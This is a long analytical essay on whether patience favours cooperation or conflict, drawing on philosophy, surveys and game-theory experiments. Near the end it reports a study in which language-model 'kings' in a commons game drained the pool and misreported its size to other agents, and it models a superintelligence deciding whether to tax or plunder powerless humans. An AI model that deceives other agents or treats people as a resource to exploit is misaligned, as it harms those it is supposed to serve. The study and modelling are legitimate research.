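In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared concern for one's own future with concern for other people. On his view, a person is connected to their later self, in the way that matters, by overlapping memories, intentions and character traits, many of which fade over the decades. A woman of 25 may have more in common with her sister than with herself at 80. If she thinks it would be irrational to ignore her pain at 80 just because she does not feel it now, she needs some other reason to ignore a stranger's pain.

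Dufner (2011), in *Subjective Prudential Value*, argues from a similar view that self-interest and morality conflict less than they seem to. In her example, a person could plot against a much-loved brother to get some extra household items when their parents die, decades from now. The items would go to a distant future self, whom the plotter has reason to care about somewhat less. The brother has also helped shape who the plotter is, so betraying him would be a little like betraying oneself.

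Dufner illustrates weaker concern for a distant self with a 20% discount. Someone who discounted strangers equally would value a dollar for a stranger as much as 80 cents for themselves. That weight is above the two-thirds needed to make cooperating worthwhile in a single prisoner's dilemma.

But a person who compares their later self to a stranger might instead come to care less about that self, without caring any more about actual strangers. They would then become less patient, and the prospect of later dealings would influence them less. So careful thought can make people less far-sighted, contrary to what the second premise of the argument requires.

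The comparison suggests another reason why far-sighted people might care about others. Saving for old age and helping a stranger both require taking seriously the interests of someone other than one's present self. If reflection strengthened that ability, it could make people more patient and more generous, even if they never noticed that generosity was useful.

### Selection for patience

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that selection over long periods favours patience, although many people expect selfishness to win, whatever individuals conclude when they reflect. Suppose two families start with the same savings and earn 5% a year on them. One spends 4% of its savings each year and the other spends 1%. After 200 years, the second family is about 350 times as rich as the first. This is true whether it is saving for an altruistic purpose, such as a hospital, or a selfish one,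 such as a monument to its founder.

Anyone who wants to influence the distant future has reason to survive and gather resources first, so an altruist can compete as hard as an egoist. Christiano thinks we have rarely seen this in history because people can't pass on their values reliably. Children develop their own aims, and a foundation has to hire staff who don't share all of its founder's values. If machines could pass on their goals exactly, selection could act on those goals much more directly.

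Altruists would not necessarily win, because a family that wanted only to fill the world with its descendants could save just as patiently. Christiano is optimistic because he also tentatively expects that once people set aside their near-term wants, most of what remains will resemble the moral ideals they already profess.

That expectation is somewhat plausible, because there is little in the year 3000 for a selfish person to want. A person who thinks only about such distant times may sound altruistic just because most of their selfish wishes concern the next few decades. Far-sighted people's values could then look pro-social even if cooperation had not been useful to anyone.

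### Whom people care about

The explanations imply different things about whom people care about. If people value others because good relations bring later benefits, we would expect them to care most about relatives, neighbours, colleagues and anyone else they might deal with again. We would expect them to care little about farm animals, prisoners without friends, or people who will be born in 500 years, since none can reward or punish them. They might still avoid hurting a neighbour's dog, but only because of the neighbour. Gauthier accepted a similar consequence of his theory, which does not directly protect animals or people too severely disabled to contribute.

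Bae, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Altruistic, More than Reputational Concerns, Drive Legacy Motives, Values, and Aspirations*, compared altruistic and egoistic motives using surveys of 904,516 people in over 100 countries. The last column of the table gives the average gap in favour of the altruistic motive, in standard deviations.

| What the surveys compared | Respondents | Where the altruistic side was clearly stronger | Gap |
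|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to have a good effect on others, or to be remembered | 8,313, mostly American | All 22 samples | 0.52 |
| Personal growth, relationships and community, or wealth, fame and image | 38,623 in 22 countries | 58 of 59 samples | 1.55 |
| Concern for others, or success, power and pleasure (students) | 7,008 | 34 of 42 countries and regions | 0.79 |
| Concern for others, or success and power (European Social Survey) | 458,177 | All 39 countries | 1.07 |
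| Concern for others, or success, wealth and pleasure (World Values Survey) | 392,395 | 75 of 78 countries | 0.78 |

These results are strong evidence that people nearly everywhere see themselves as caring more about others than about status, but weaker evidence about whom they care for. The World Values Survey measured concern for others with one question about looking after the environment and one about helping people nearby. People nearby are the most likely future partners, so someone who valued only useful relationships might also say that helping them is important. The largest gap, 1.55, comes from surveys that counted personal growth, and sometimes physical health, as altruistic.

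The questions about legacy are more useful here because one asked how important it was to respondents that their actions help future people, who can't reciprocate. But the same score also measured how much respondents wanted to affect others positively, and those others could be friends and colleagues, who can reciprocate.

People may also exaggerate their altruism. Bae and colleagues argue that exaggeration can't fully explain the gap, because it was about twice as large among people who had given a kidney or part of their liver to a stranger (1.08 standard deviations) and among effective altruists, who give much of their income to charities they consider especially effective (1.15). These larger gaps show that the questions measure something real, but not how much ordinary respondents exaggerate. On average, ordinary respondents rated helping others 0.72 points higher than being remembered,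 and organ donors rated it 1.42 points higher. If everyone overstated the difference by 0.7 points, the true gap would be almost zero for ordinary respondents and still about 0.7 for organ donors.

The differences between countries are also inconclusive. In the World Values Survey, the gap was larger in more individualistic and more developed countries. If close, lasting ties produced concern for others, one might expect a larger gap in less individualistic countries, where such ties are often stronger. But people in developed countries also live longer and can rely more on courts and contracts, which lengthens their horizons in other ways. Bae and colleagues note that the seven countries with the smallest or reversed gaps had low levels of development and serious internal strife, and people there may have had less reason to count on future dealings.

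The organ donors are better evidence of concern for people who can never repay, because they acted on it. They gave anonymously to strangers and could expect no publicity. Some met with suspicion when others found out. Such donors are rare, but smaller sacrifices are common, such as the gifts that nearly half of Dreber's students made to a stranger who could not respond.

Bae and colleagues also cite research finding that concern for future generations is widespread in the Western world. They did not ask about animals directly, but many countries forbid cruelty to animals while permitting farms that keep them in very poor conditions. People evidently care about animals, though not nearly as much as about each other. The horizon account predicts weaker concern for those who can't repay, but it doesn't easily explain why people have any concern for them at all.

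A defender of the account could say that feelings which evolved for dealing with partners extend to strangers and animals by mistake. That may explain the feelings, but it is harder to explain why people still approve of them after careful thought, when they could recognise and correct the mistake. Effective altruists reason at length about whom to help, and many conclude that distance shouldn't matter. They may have been unusually altruistic to begin with, so they are poor evidence that reflection *causes* wider concern. But they show that people can think hard about their values without limiting their concern to those who might repay them.

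### Other reasons to care

Empathy explains part of this pattern better than expected repayment does. A person can feel distress at the sight of an injured stranger or a whimpering dog without considering what either could do in return. Bae and colleagues cite research showing that people who donate organs to strangers empathise unusually strongly with strangers who are suffering. Empathy also tends to be stronger for those who are close and visible, so weaker concern for distant people does not favour the horizon account over the empathy account.

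Even empathetic help may not be entirely for the other person's sake. In a 1987 experiment by Robert Cialdini and colleagues, people who felt strong empathy helped less if they believed that helping could not improve their own mood. Empathy also does little for people who don't exist yet, because someone who wants to protect the climate of the year 2500 has no particular person to empathize with.

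A wish for approval can explain those cases, because people can admire almost any kind of concern. A community that respects those who protect forests or treat animals gently gives its members a reason to do the same, and over time many come to share the value. This would also help explain why the surveys differ between countries. South Korean students, for example, rated success, power and pleasure clearly above concern for others, while French and German students strongly favoured concern for others.

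Time horizons also partly explain why people want approval, since a good reputation brings later benefits. But it matters whether people want approval for those benefits or for its own sake. Brent Simpson and Robb Willer found in 2008 that people they had classed as egoists were generous mainly in public, while those they had classed as altruists were generous whether or not anyone was watching. A 2023 study by Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues found that people see public generosity as less virtuous than private generosity. Anyone who wants to be admired therefore has a reason to become sincerely generous, which is Gauthier's argument applied to admiration instead of contracts.

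People also have to justify themselves to one another. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that this gradually makes moral thinking more impartial. A villager who takes more than a fair share of the water can't defend this to the others by saying that it benefits him. He has to give a reason they could accept, such as having more children to feed. Once he has appealed to the needs of children, someone can ask why the children in the next village don't count. They can then ask the same about animals that suffer, or about people who will need water in 200 years.

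This explains particularly well why people endorse broader values on reflection than they act on. Reflecting on one's values is much like defending them to an imaginary audience, and an audience can hold someone to a principle they find inconvenient. But being able to defend a principle doesn't give someone much motive to act on it. For example, someone may concede that the children in the next village matter just as much as those in their own, and still refuse to share the water.

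Justification may have begun among people who had to keep living together, so the shadow of the future could be part of its history. But once they argue about reasons, their conclusions can extend to people and animals who will never be useful to them. The argument's fourth premise, that preferences look pro-social on reflection *because* cooperation is advantageous, is therefore at best incomplete. It explains loyalty to friends and partners much better than it explains concern for farm animals or distant generations.

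### Does a useful origin count against a value?

Suppose Hume's surviving farmer learns that he came to care about his neighbours because they helped him with his harvests. Does he now have a reason to stop bringing in corn for the widow, who can't repay him?

If he helps the widow only because he expects something in return, he has reason to stop, because helping her no longer serves that purpose. The same is true of the islander's habit of ignoring threats once the rescuers have landed. But if he cares about the widow for her own sake, learning what caused him to care doesn't take away his reason for helping her, which is that her corn will rot if nobody brings it in.

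He might wonder whether he should try to get rid of his concern for the widow. If he judges by everything he now cares about, her welfare counts, so becoming indifferent to her would be a loss. The discovery would clearly favour changing only if he put his own interests above all his other values.

But his concern for his own interests also arose because it was useful. Animals that didn't mind pain or hunger left fewer descendants, and the fear of death presumably evolved for the same reason. If such an origin discredited a value, it would discredit self-interest as well as kindness, so the farmer would have no reason to give up one for the sake of the other.

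A value's origins matter more when it depends on a belief. Someone may be honest because they were taught that cheats are always caught. If they discover that their parents made this up to keep them out of trouble, they need another reason to be honest. Some philosophers think that moral beliefs in general face a similar problem. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that if natural selection shaped people's values without regard to any independent moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those values to match it. Her argument threatens the farmer's confidence that he has discovered a moral fact, but not his affection for the widow, which never depended on a theory about moral facts.

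Learning where a value came from can also make its limits look arbitrary. Suppose the farmer realises that his concern stops at the edge of the valley because people further away could never help with his harvest. If what he cares about is that people don't go hungry, he has no reason to stop there, and he may begin to care about strangers too. A neighbour could learn the same history and decide to help fewer people, because he already cared mainly about his own comfort.

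## When a longer future favours fighting for control

In Axelrod's repeated prisoner's dilemma, neither player can eliminate the other. But a kingdom that conquers its neighbour, or a firm that bankrupts its only competitor, does not have to deal with that rival again. When players can affect their chance of meeting again in this way, patience can make fighting more attractive, because a winner who values the future gains more from a lasting victory.

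In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) modelled conflict over two periods and found that agents wasted more on fighting when they valued the future more. Waste also increased when resources could grow faster, when the agents started out richer, and when fighting was more effective.

Those agents had no option to settle their dispute. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, added that option and found that war could still occur, even though settling was better in the short run. Two sides that settle share today's prize, but each gives up the chance to win a permanent advantage. That chance is worth more to those who care more about the future.

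### Fighting as an investment

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) gives the clearest version of the argument. Two sides, A and B, compete for a prize worth Y in every round. Neither can rely on the other to disarm, so they spend e_A and e_B on arms each round. If they fight, they destroy D of that round's prize, and the loser drops out for good. The winner gets all of Y in every later round and no longer needs arms.

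A settlement can include a payment from one side to the other. So if settling gives the two sides a larger combined total than fighting, they can divide it in a way that both prefer. Settling for ever gives them a combined

(Y − e_A − e_B)/(1 − δ),

and fighting now gives them

Y − D − e_A − e_B + δY/(1 − δ).

Fighting loses D once and saves e_A + e_B in every later round. It is therefore worth more when δ(e_A + e_B)/(1 − δ) > D, or

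δ > D/(e_A + e_B + D).

If the prize is 100, a fight destroys 30 and each side spends 30 on arms, the threshold is 30/90, or one-third. Each side's chance of winning doesn't change the threshold, because it affects only how the two sides would divide the prize if they settled.

The table gives the expected total for each side when they have equal chances of winning and would split the prize equally.

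| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Fight | 5 | 55 | 155 |

Starting a fight loses a side 15 points in the first round but gains it an average of 30 in each later round. Patience therefore encourages fighting, whereas it discourages cheating a partner who uses grim trigger, because cheating gains points at first and loses them later.

The only advantage of fighting is no longer having to pay for arms. If arms cost each side 5 instead of 30, the threshold would rise to 0.75, and if they were free, no amount of patience would make fighting worthwhile. But patient sides may also spend more on arms, because they have more to lose. When McBride and Skaperdas let the two sides choose how much to spend, and a fight destroyed half of the prize, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubled spending on arms.

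Both sides would do better still if they disarmed and took 50 each in every round, but such an agreement is hard to keep. Suppose one side secretly spends 30 on arms and attacks, and is certain to beat its unarmed rival. It gets 40 in that round, after paying for the arms and losing 30 of the prize, and 100 in every later round. Attacking is then better than keeping the peace once δ is above one-sixth. A threat to retaliate later can't prevent this, because the victim won't be there to carry it out.

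Concern for the rival is also less of a safeguard than it was in the single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the points are dollars, and the attacker counts each dollar the victim loses as a loss of *a* dollars of its own. Attacking is then worthwhile when

δ > (1 + 5a)/6.

An *a* of two-thirds was enough to make cooperation the better choice in a single prisoner's dilemma. Here, an attacker with the same *a* still benefits from attacking once δ is above about 0.72. At δ = 0.99, an attacker would hold back only if its *a* were nearly 0.99 or higher. In each later round the attacker gains exactly what the victim loses, so a patient attacker will hold back only if it cares about the victim almost as much as about itself. An agent that refuses on principle to break agreements would hold back at any discount factor.

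### Students who could split or fight

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model on 72 students in Los Angeles. The prize was 100, arms cost 30 each and a fight destroyed 30. Once per match, each student chose to split the prize or fight for it, and that choice applied to every later round. If either student in a pair chose to fight, which the instructions called "flipping", the computer picked the winner at random.

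The experiment used the same continuation probabilities and the same method of pairing students as Dal Bó's study of the prisoner's dilemma, which also took place in Los Angeles.

| | Probability 0 | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices to fight | 27% | 63% | 66% |
| Pairs that settled peacefully | 51% | 13% | 8% |
| Cooperative choices in Dal Bó's open-ended games | 9% | 27% | 38% |

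A longer expected future made students more cooperative in one game and more likely to fight in the other. The difference between 63% and 66% could easily be chance, even though fighting was much more profitable at the higher probability. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students may not have wanted to risk losing.

Most students seem to have understood the reasoning. Afterwards, 52 of the 72 said they had become more willing to fight as the continuation probability rose, and could explain why. Two-thirds of those 52 had fought more often at both of the higher probabilities than at zero, compared with 4 of the other 20.

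This is good evidence that people see the value of a decisive victory when the future is longer, but weaker evidence that they would harm someone to get one. At the two higher probabilities, fighting raised the expected earnings of *both* students, so even a student who cared about the other as much as themselves might have chosen it. The loser also lost only 30 points, out of a starting balance of at least 240. The students could not choose to disarm, so the experiment didn't test whether patient people would attack a rival who had disarmed.

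### A rival who is getting stronger

The two sides in that model can be equally strong throughout, whereas in a model James Fearon proposed in 1995, war happens because one side expects to become weaker. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested how a longer future affects this kind of conflict.

Two sides, A and B, divide a resource worth 1 in every round. A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or fights. Fighting costs each side *c*, and the winner owns the whole resource from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first round and rises to p₂ in the second, where it stays. B knows that A will offer worse terms once it is stronger, and A has no way to bind itself not to. B therefore fights in the first round if even getting the whole resource in that round would not make up for the later terms. This happens when

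δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

In Tingley's experiment, p₁ was 0.3, p₂ was 0.7 and *c* was 0.2, so the threshold was δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.7, fighting immediately is worth 2.13 to B, while taking everything in the first round and accepting A's terms afterwards is worth 1.56. At δ = 0.3, the same options are worth 0.80 and 1.07, so A can keep the peace by offering B about 73% of the resource in the first round.

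Tingley had 36 students play at a continuation probability of 0.3 and another 36 at 0.7. Each group went through the series of opponents twice. In the first series, the two groups rejected almost the same share of first-round offers. In the second, the 0.3 group rejected 51% and the 0.7 group rejected 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was much clearer among offers of at least 70% of the resource, where the 0.3 group rejected 35% and the 0.7 group rejected 61%.

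The model predicts the direction of this change better than it predicts the amount of fighting. At a continuation probability of 0.3, it predicts no fighting. But the students in A's position offered an average of 63% in the second series, less than the 73% that the model predicts B would demand.

In this model, which doesn't include arms, war occurs because A can't give B more than the whole resource in the first round. If A could borrow against its future income to pay B more, the two sides could avoid fighting. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, by contrast, larger payments wouldn't help, because above the threshold no settlement leaves both sides better off than fighting.

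### When the damage lasts

McBride and Skaperdas assumed that a fight destroys the same amount however heavily armed the two sides are, and that the full prize returns in the next round. Smith, Houser and colleagues changed both assumptions in *The Costs of Conflict*. In their main treatment, a fight destroyed 10 points of a 100-point prize in every round for each unit of arms that either side had bought. In a comparison treatment, a fight destroyed 10 points in every round regardless of the number of arms.

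The 108 students at George Mason University could each buy up to five units of arms, and then chose whether to share the prize or fight for it. Every match had a 0.75 chance of continuing after each round, so matches lasted four rounds on average. When arms cost 10 points a unit, the students chose to fight 37.5% of the time if destruction depended on arms, and 72.4% of the time if it didn't.

Suppose each side has two units of arms and the match lasts four rounds. Sharing the prize earns each side 30 points a round, or 120 in all. If destruction depends on arms, a fight leaves a prize of 60 in every round. Each side then expects 30 points a round but spends 20 on arms only once, so its expected total is 100. If a fight destroys only 10 points a round, each side expects a total of 160 from fighting.

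When the calculation is repeated for longer matches, lasting damage limits the effect of a longer future. If destruction depends on arms, sharing remains 20 points better however many rounds there are, because each additional round saves a side 20 points in arms if it has fought but also lowers its expected share of the prize by 20 points. When arms cost 30 points a unit, the saving is larger than the loss, so fighting becomes the better choice from the second round on. The students fought more at that price, in 55% of choices.

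In both of Smith and colleagues' models, adding rounds either makes fighting more attractive or, as it does with the cheaper arms, leaves sharing's advantage over fighting unchanged. The experiment didn't vary the continuation probability, so it provides evidence about the effects of destruction and the price of arms, but not about the effect of a longer future.

### Holding out for better terms

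A long future can also cause trouble between two sides that cannot eliminate each other. They have to settle the terms of an agreement before they can keep it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled these two stages together.

In the first stage, two states choose between two deals. The first deal gives them *x* and 1 − *x* a year, and the second gives them *y* and 1 − *y*. Because *x* is larger than *y*, the first state prefers the first deal and the second state prefers the second. Each can hold out in the hope that the other will give in, but they lose c₁ and c₂ for each year without an agreement. In the second stage, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a long future makes the agreement easier to enforce for the usual reasons.

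If the states don't agree at once, the expected delay is

(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where *r* is the rate at which they discount the future each year. Fearon gives an example in which *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and both costs are 5. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected delay is one year. At 1% it is ten years. The better deal is worth more to a patient state because the state values all the years in which it will benefit. Waiting also matters less to it, since an agreement next year is worth almost as much as one today.

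By the states' own standards, the more patient pair loses no more from the delay than the less patient one. In this example, the delay accounts for an average of about one-eleventh of the total weight they put on the future, whatever the discount rate. But however the states weigh the delay, people still have to live through ten years without an arms treaty.

This result depends on there being only two possible deals. When bargainers can divide the gains however they like and know everything about each other, standard models predict an immediate agreement, no matter how patient the bargainers are. When they are unsure how much the other side needs a deal, some but not all equilibria involve long delays. Fearon notes that a state may then hold out to show that it can bear the delay, and a patient state has to hold out longer to be convincing.

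Trade negotiations fit this pattern. In the Kennedy Round, the important concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority ran out. In talks over the following decades, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon accepts that complicated subjects and domestic politics also slow negotiations, so these examples don't isolate the effect of patience.

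They may also mislead us about which problem is more serious. States have little reason to bargain hard over an agreement that they expect everyone to break. The negotiations we observe are therefore mostly those where enforcement already looked possible, which makes bargaining look like the main obstacle to cooperation.

### Whether the victim survives

The folk theorem and the models of fighting for control are consistent. In both, patience gives more weight to later rounds. Patience therefore supports cooperation if betrayal makes those rounds worse for the betrayer, and fighting if betrayal makes them better. Under grim trigger, they get worse because the victim is still there and stops cooperating. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, they get better because a fight removes one of the two sides, which raises a side's average payoff from 20 points a round to 50.

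*The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) compares these cases in a single model of two states that can arm, negotiate and fight repeatedly. The model assumes that diplomacy never fails, so the states always avoid an equilibrium if another is better for both. If neither state can eliminate the other, sufficiently patient states can live in peace without arms. If the winner of a war can sometimes eliminate the loser permanently, greater patience makes such a peace harder to sustain, and war becomes unavoidable as δ approaches 1.

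If the loser eventually recovers, patient states can cooperate again, although often only in cycles of peace and war. Caro-Burnett and colleagues give the example of Napoleon, who returned to power after his enemies had exiled him to Elba in 1814.

The surprise attack on an unarmed rival shows how much the length of the loser's absence matters. Suppose the rival returns after a set number of rounds, and from then on the two sides arm and fight whenever both are present, with equal chances of winning. The attacker still gets 40 points in the round of the attack and 100 a round while the rival is away. But it loses the 50 points a round it could have had from a lasting peace.

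| Rounds before the loser returns | Lowest δ at which patience prevents the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.992 |
| Never returns | None is enough |

If the loser is away for ten rounds, a side with δ = 0.9 would attack and one with δ = 0.995 would not. Very impatient sides don't attack either, because attacking would get them 40 points now instead of 50. Making an agent more patient could therefore turn it from peaceful to aggressive and then back to peaceful.

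Other states can retaliate on the victim's behalf. In the armed peace with a prize of 100, they could remove the incentive to fight, at any discount factor, by making the winner lose at least 60 points in every later round, which would cancel what the two sides save on arms. Most models of fighting for control leave out this protection because they have only two sides, so they apply best where outsiders can't or won't get involved.

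For a longer future to favour fighting, the prize must also keep its value once the rival is gone. A state can use a conquered oilfield without its former owners, but a shopkeeper can't earn anything without customers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the 3 points a round come from the partner's cooperation, so a player who eliminated the partner would usually lose those points.

The table lists the conditions that favour each result.

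| | Patience supports cooperation | Patience favours fighting |
|---|---|---|
| The loser | Survives or soon recovers, or has allies who will retaliate | Disappears or stays weak for a long time |
| The source of the gains | Mostly the other side's cooperation | A prize that one side can enjoy alone |
| Arms | Cheap to maintain, or limited by an agreement that both sides can enforce | Expensive, with no enforceable limit |
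| The damage from a fight | Large or permanent | Small and temporary |
| The balance of power | Stable | Shifting towards one side, which can't promise restraint |

*Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) finds that two sides may stay at peace without arms even in a single round, if war would be destructive enough and their resources are similar enough. A much poorer side may prefer war because it has less to lose and more to take. Using a related model, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) finds that states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows.

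Soldiers and governments in the same war can face different conditions. The First World War soldiers Axelrod studied faced an enemy who could hit back the next day. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the soldiers' governments kept fighting, long after it was clear that neither side would win quickly, partly because each hoped for lasting dominance. This is a conjecture about motives, and historians have offered many other explanations, but it fits the model, in which a distant and permanent victory can justify heavy losses now to anyone who cares enough about the future.

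## An agent too strong to be punished

A side that wins a lasting victory may go on living among people too weak to threaten it. According to the fifth premise of the argument about long horizons, an agent in that position has no reason to keep cooperating with them if it cooperated only as a means to something else.

### How power raises the threshold

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger supports cooperation when

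δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The punishment payoff, P, is usually 1, but a player who grows stronger can raise it. Suppose Rose runs a mill and relies on Bill for grain. If she buys her own fields, she might get 2 points a round after a break with Bill, instead of 1. With better machinery she might get 2.5, and with enough land and machinery she might get 3, which is as much as she gets by cooperating with him.

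| Rose's payoff after a breakdown (P) | Lowest δ at which she cooperates | Average horizon at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 5 rounds |
| 3 | None is enough | None is enough |

When P is 3, the formula gives a threshold of 1, and every discount factor is below that. Rose gains 2 points at once by cheating and loses nothing later, however much she cares about the future.

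A very patient player changes its behaviour late and suddenly. With δ = 0.99, Rose would keep cooperating until P reached about 2.98. Bill could see her deal honestly with him through almost her whole rise to power, but he could learn little from that record about what she would do at the end.

Bill can delay that point by accepting worse terms. In the earlier lopsided bargain, he often cooperates while she defects, so she averages 4.2 points a round and he averages 1.2. Even if P is 3, cheating would lose her 1.2 points in each later round, so she keeps to the bargain if her δ is at least about 0.63. But no arrangement can give her more than about 4.33 points while leaving him the 1 point he could get without her. Once P is higher than that, he has no better bargain to offer her. If he can't refuse to cooperate, she can take 5 points in every round.

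### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagines rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel their resentment. He thinks people would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice. The creatures could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever people wanted, with "our compassion and kindness the only check".

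Hume uses "justice" mainly to mean the rules about property and promises, which he thinks exist because they are useful to the people who keep them. He therefore accepts something like the fifth premise for justice but not for compassion, which doesn't depend on getting anything in return.

Hume doesn't think compassion is reliable, though. He says that people are plainly in this position towards animals, and that Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans tempted them to imagine themselves in it too and to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". He also says that men are strong enough together to keep women in subjection, but that women can usually break up the alliance. A group that is dominant only while it stays united is less secure than a single dominant agent.

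In *Hume on Resentment*, Baier (1980) points out that rules can protect those who had no part in making them. Children don't make laws, but adults can agree on laws that give children rights. She suggests reading Hume charitably, as claiming only that the weak can't count on the rules of the strong to protect them. On that reading, the strong may still have their own reasons for including the weak.

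### Avoiding a bully

Many strong agents still need others, who may be able to stay away. In *Avoiding the Bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) simulated groups of agents who met in pairs to contest a resource. In each meeting, one agent hosted and the other visited, and each chose to fight or defer. In the main simulations, if one fought and the other deferred, the one who fought got 1 and the other got 0.4. If both deferred, each got 0.6. If both fought, the higher-ranked agent got an amount *f* and the other got nothing.

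The agents could avoid fights by following a convention, such as hosts always deferring to visitors. But when *f* is above 0.4, an agent who outranks everyone does better by fighting, whatever the other agent does. Foley and colleagues call such agents bullies.

When 20 agents met at random, more of them became bullies as *f* rose, and the convention broke down at around *f* = 0.7. Agents in the top half of the ranking then always fought, and those in the bottom half always deferred. When agents could choose whom to visit, a few bullies still emerged, at most about a fifth of the group. But the others learned not to visit them, and most agents kept to the convention even at the highest values of *f*. Lower-ranked agents ended up with more than higher-ranked ones because they received more visitors.

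In a third version, an agent's rank depended on its accumulated earnings. Bullies lost visitors, fell in the ranking and became cooperative again. They then attracted visitors and rose again, and over time inequality disappeared.

None of this required patience or organising against the bullies, since the agents only repeated choices that had worked well before. But staying away hurts a bully only if the bully benefits from having visitors. Hosts couldn't turn anyone away, so even an isolated bully could keep visiting others and taking from them. The bullies also couldn't stop anyone from choosing other partners, though a dominant agent might be able to.

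### Kings among language models

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) put language models in a game they could not quit. Four agents, all running on the same model, shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled before the next round, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapsed if they left less than $12. Each round, an agent earned a third of the money it took and a quarter of what the group left.

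In the basic game, the agents moved at the same time and could each take up to $30. In the other three, one agent had more power:

- A boss saw what the others had taken before choosing, but had the same $30 limit.
- A king also moved last, and could take everything that was left.
- A king with control of information could also misreport the size of the pool to the others.

Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could misreport. The table gives the share for six of the models. Each figure in the table comes from only five runs.

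| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The labels "king" and "peasant" don't seem to explain the collapses. Borah repeated the king game with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, calling the agents by letters instead, and got nearly the same results. Kings who could misreport the size of the pool did so in 94% of rounds, usually by understating it, which gave the others a reason to take less.

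But most of these kings were not pursuing their own long-run interest. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes all of it earns 25 and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns 20 and the pool recovers to $120, so he could earn more than 240 over 12 rounds. A far-sighted and entirely selfish king would therefore preserve the pool, provided the others did not drain it first. (With o4-mini, the weaker agents took more than a sustainable share in every round of the king game.)

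When asked directly in a separate test, all six models chose the sustainable strategy over immediate maximum extraction at least 92% of the time. The collapses are therefore evidence that these models often failed to act on what they could work out. Stronger models have since replaced them and might make better use of the same position.

The kings who did preserve the pool fit the fifth premise more closely. In those runs, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last round, when there was no later pool to protect.

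### Rulers who tax instead of plundering

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) used a king's interest in a lasting resource to explain how governments arise. His example is Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. Warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, yet most people under Feng apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he fought.

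A roving bandit takes everything, since another bandit will take whatever he leaves. People then have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit" who controls all the theft in a territory does better by taking only part of what people produce, so that they keep working. He also benefits from protecting them. If he takes a third of any increase in their income, he will spend money on roads and public order until the last dollar raises their income by only $3. Olson calls this stake in people's income an encompassing interest in the territory.

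Such a ruler still takes as much as he can. Suppose his subjects would produce 100 units without a tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1 unit. He collects the most with a 50% tax, which lowers output to 50 units, split evenly between him and his subjects. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

The ruler must also expect to stay in power. If an orchard is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last 10 years collects more by seizing and selling it, while one who expects to last 30 years collects more by taxing it (ignoring discounting).

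Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have behaved much as Olson's theory predicts. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) found that when demand rose for coltan, a mineral too bulky to hide, armed groups settled at the mines, collected customs duties and provided protection. These settled groups made people better off.

An international military operation later permanently stopped armed groups from taxing certain villages. *On the Ends of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues) found that the same groups then began violently robbing those villages. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues) reports that this did not happen when the state negotiated with the rebels instead. Because the groups and their victims were the same before and after the operation, the change in the groups'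 behavior is good evidence that the prospect of future taxes had restrained them. But the operation also took away their income, which may have made them more desperate.

### Would a superintelligence tax people?

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies Olson's reasoning to an AI system that is far more capable than people and gives no weight to their welfare. Suppose it wants zinc, which people produce, and no government can punish it for stealing. People cannot escape, so it can plunder or tax them.

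Thompson's condition uses some of the same letters as the prisoner's dilemma with different meanings. S is the gain from plunder in the first year, T is the yearly tax, and *s* is the yearly yield after plunder, when people have less reason to produce. Taxing is at least as good as plundering when

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S is 10, T is 6 and *s* is 2, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, taxing people is worth 60 to the superintelligence and plundering them is worth 28.

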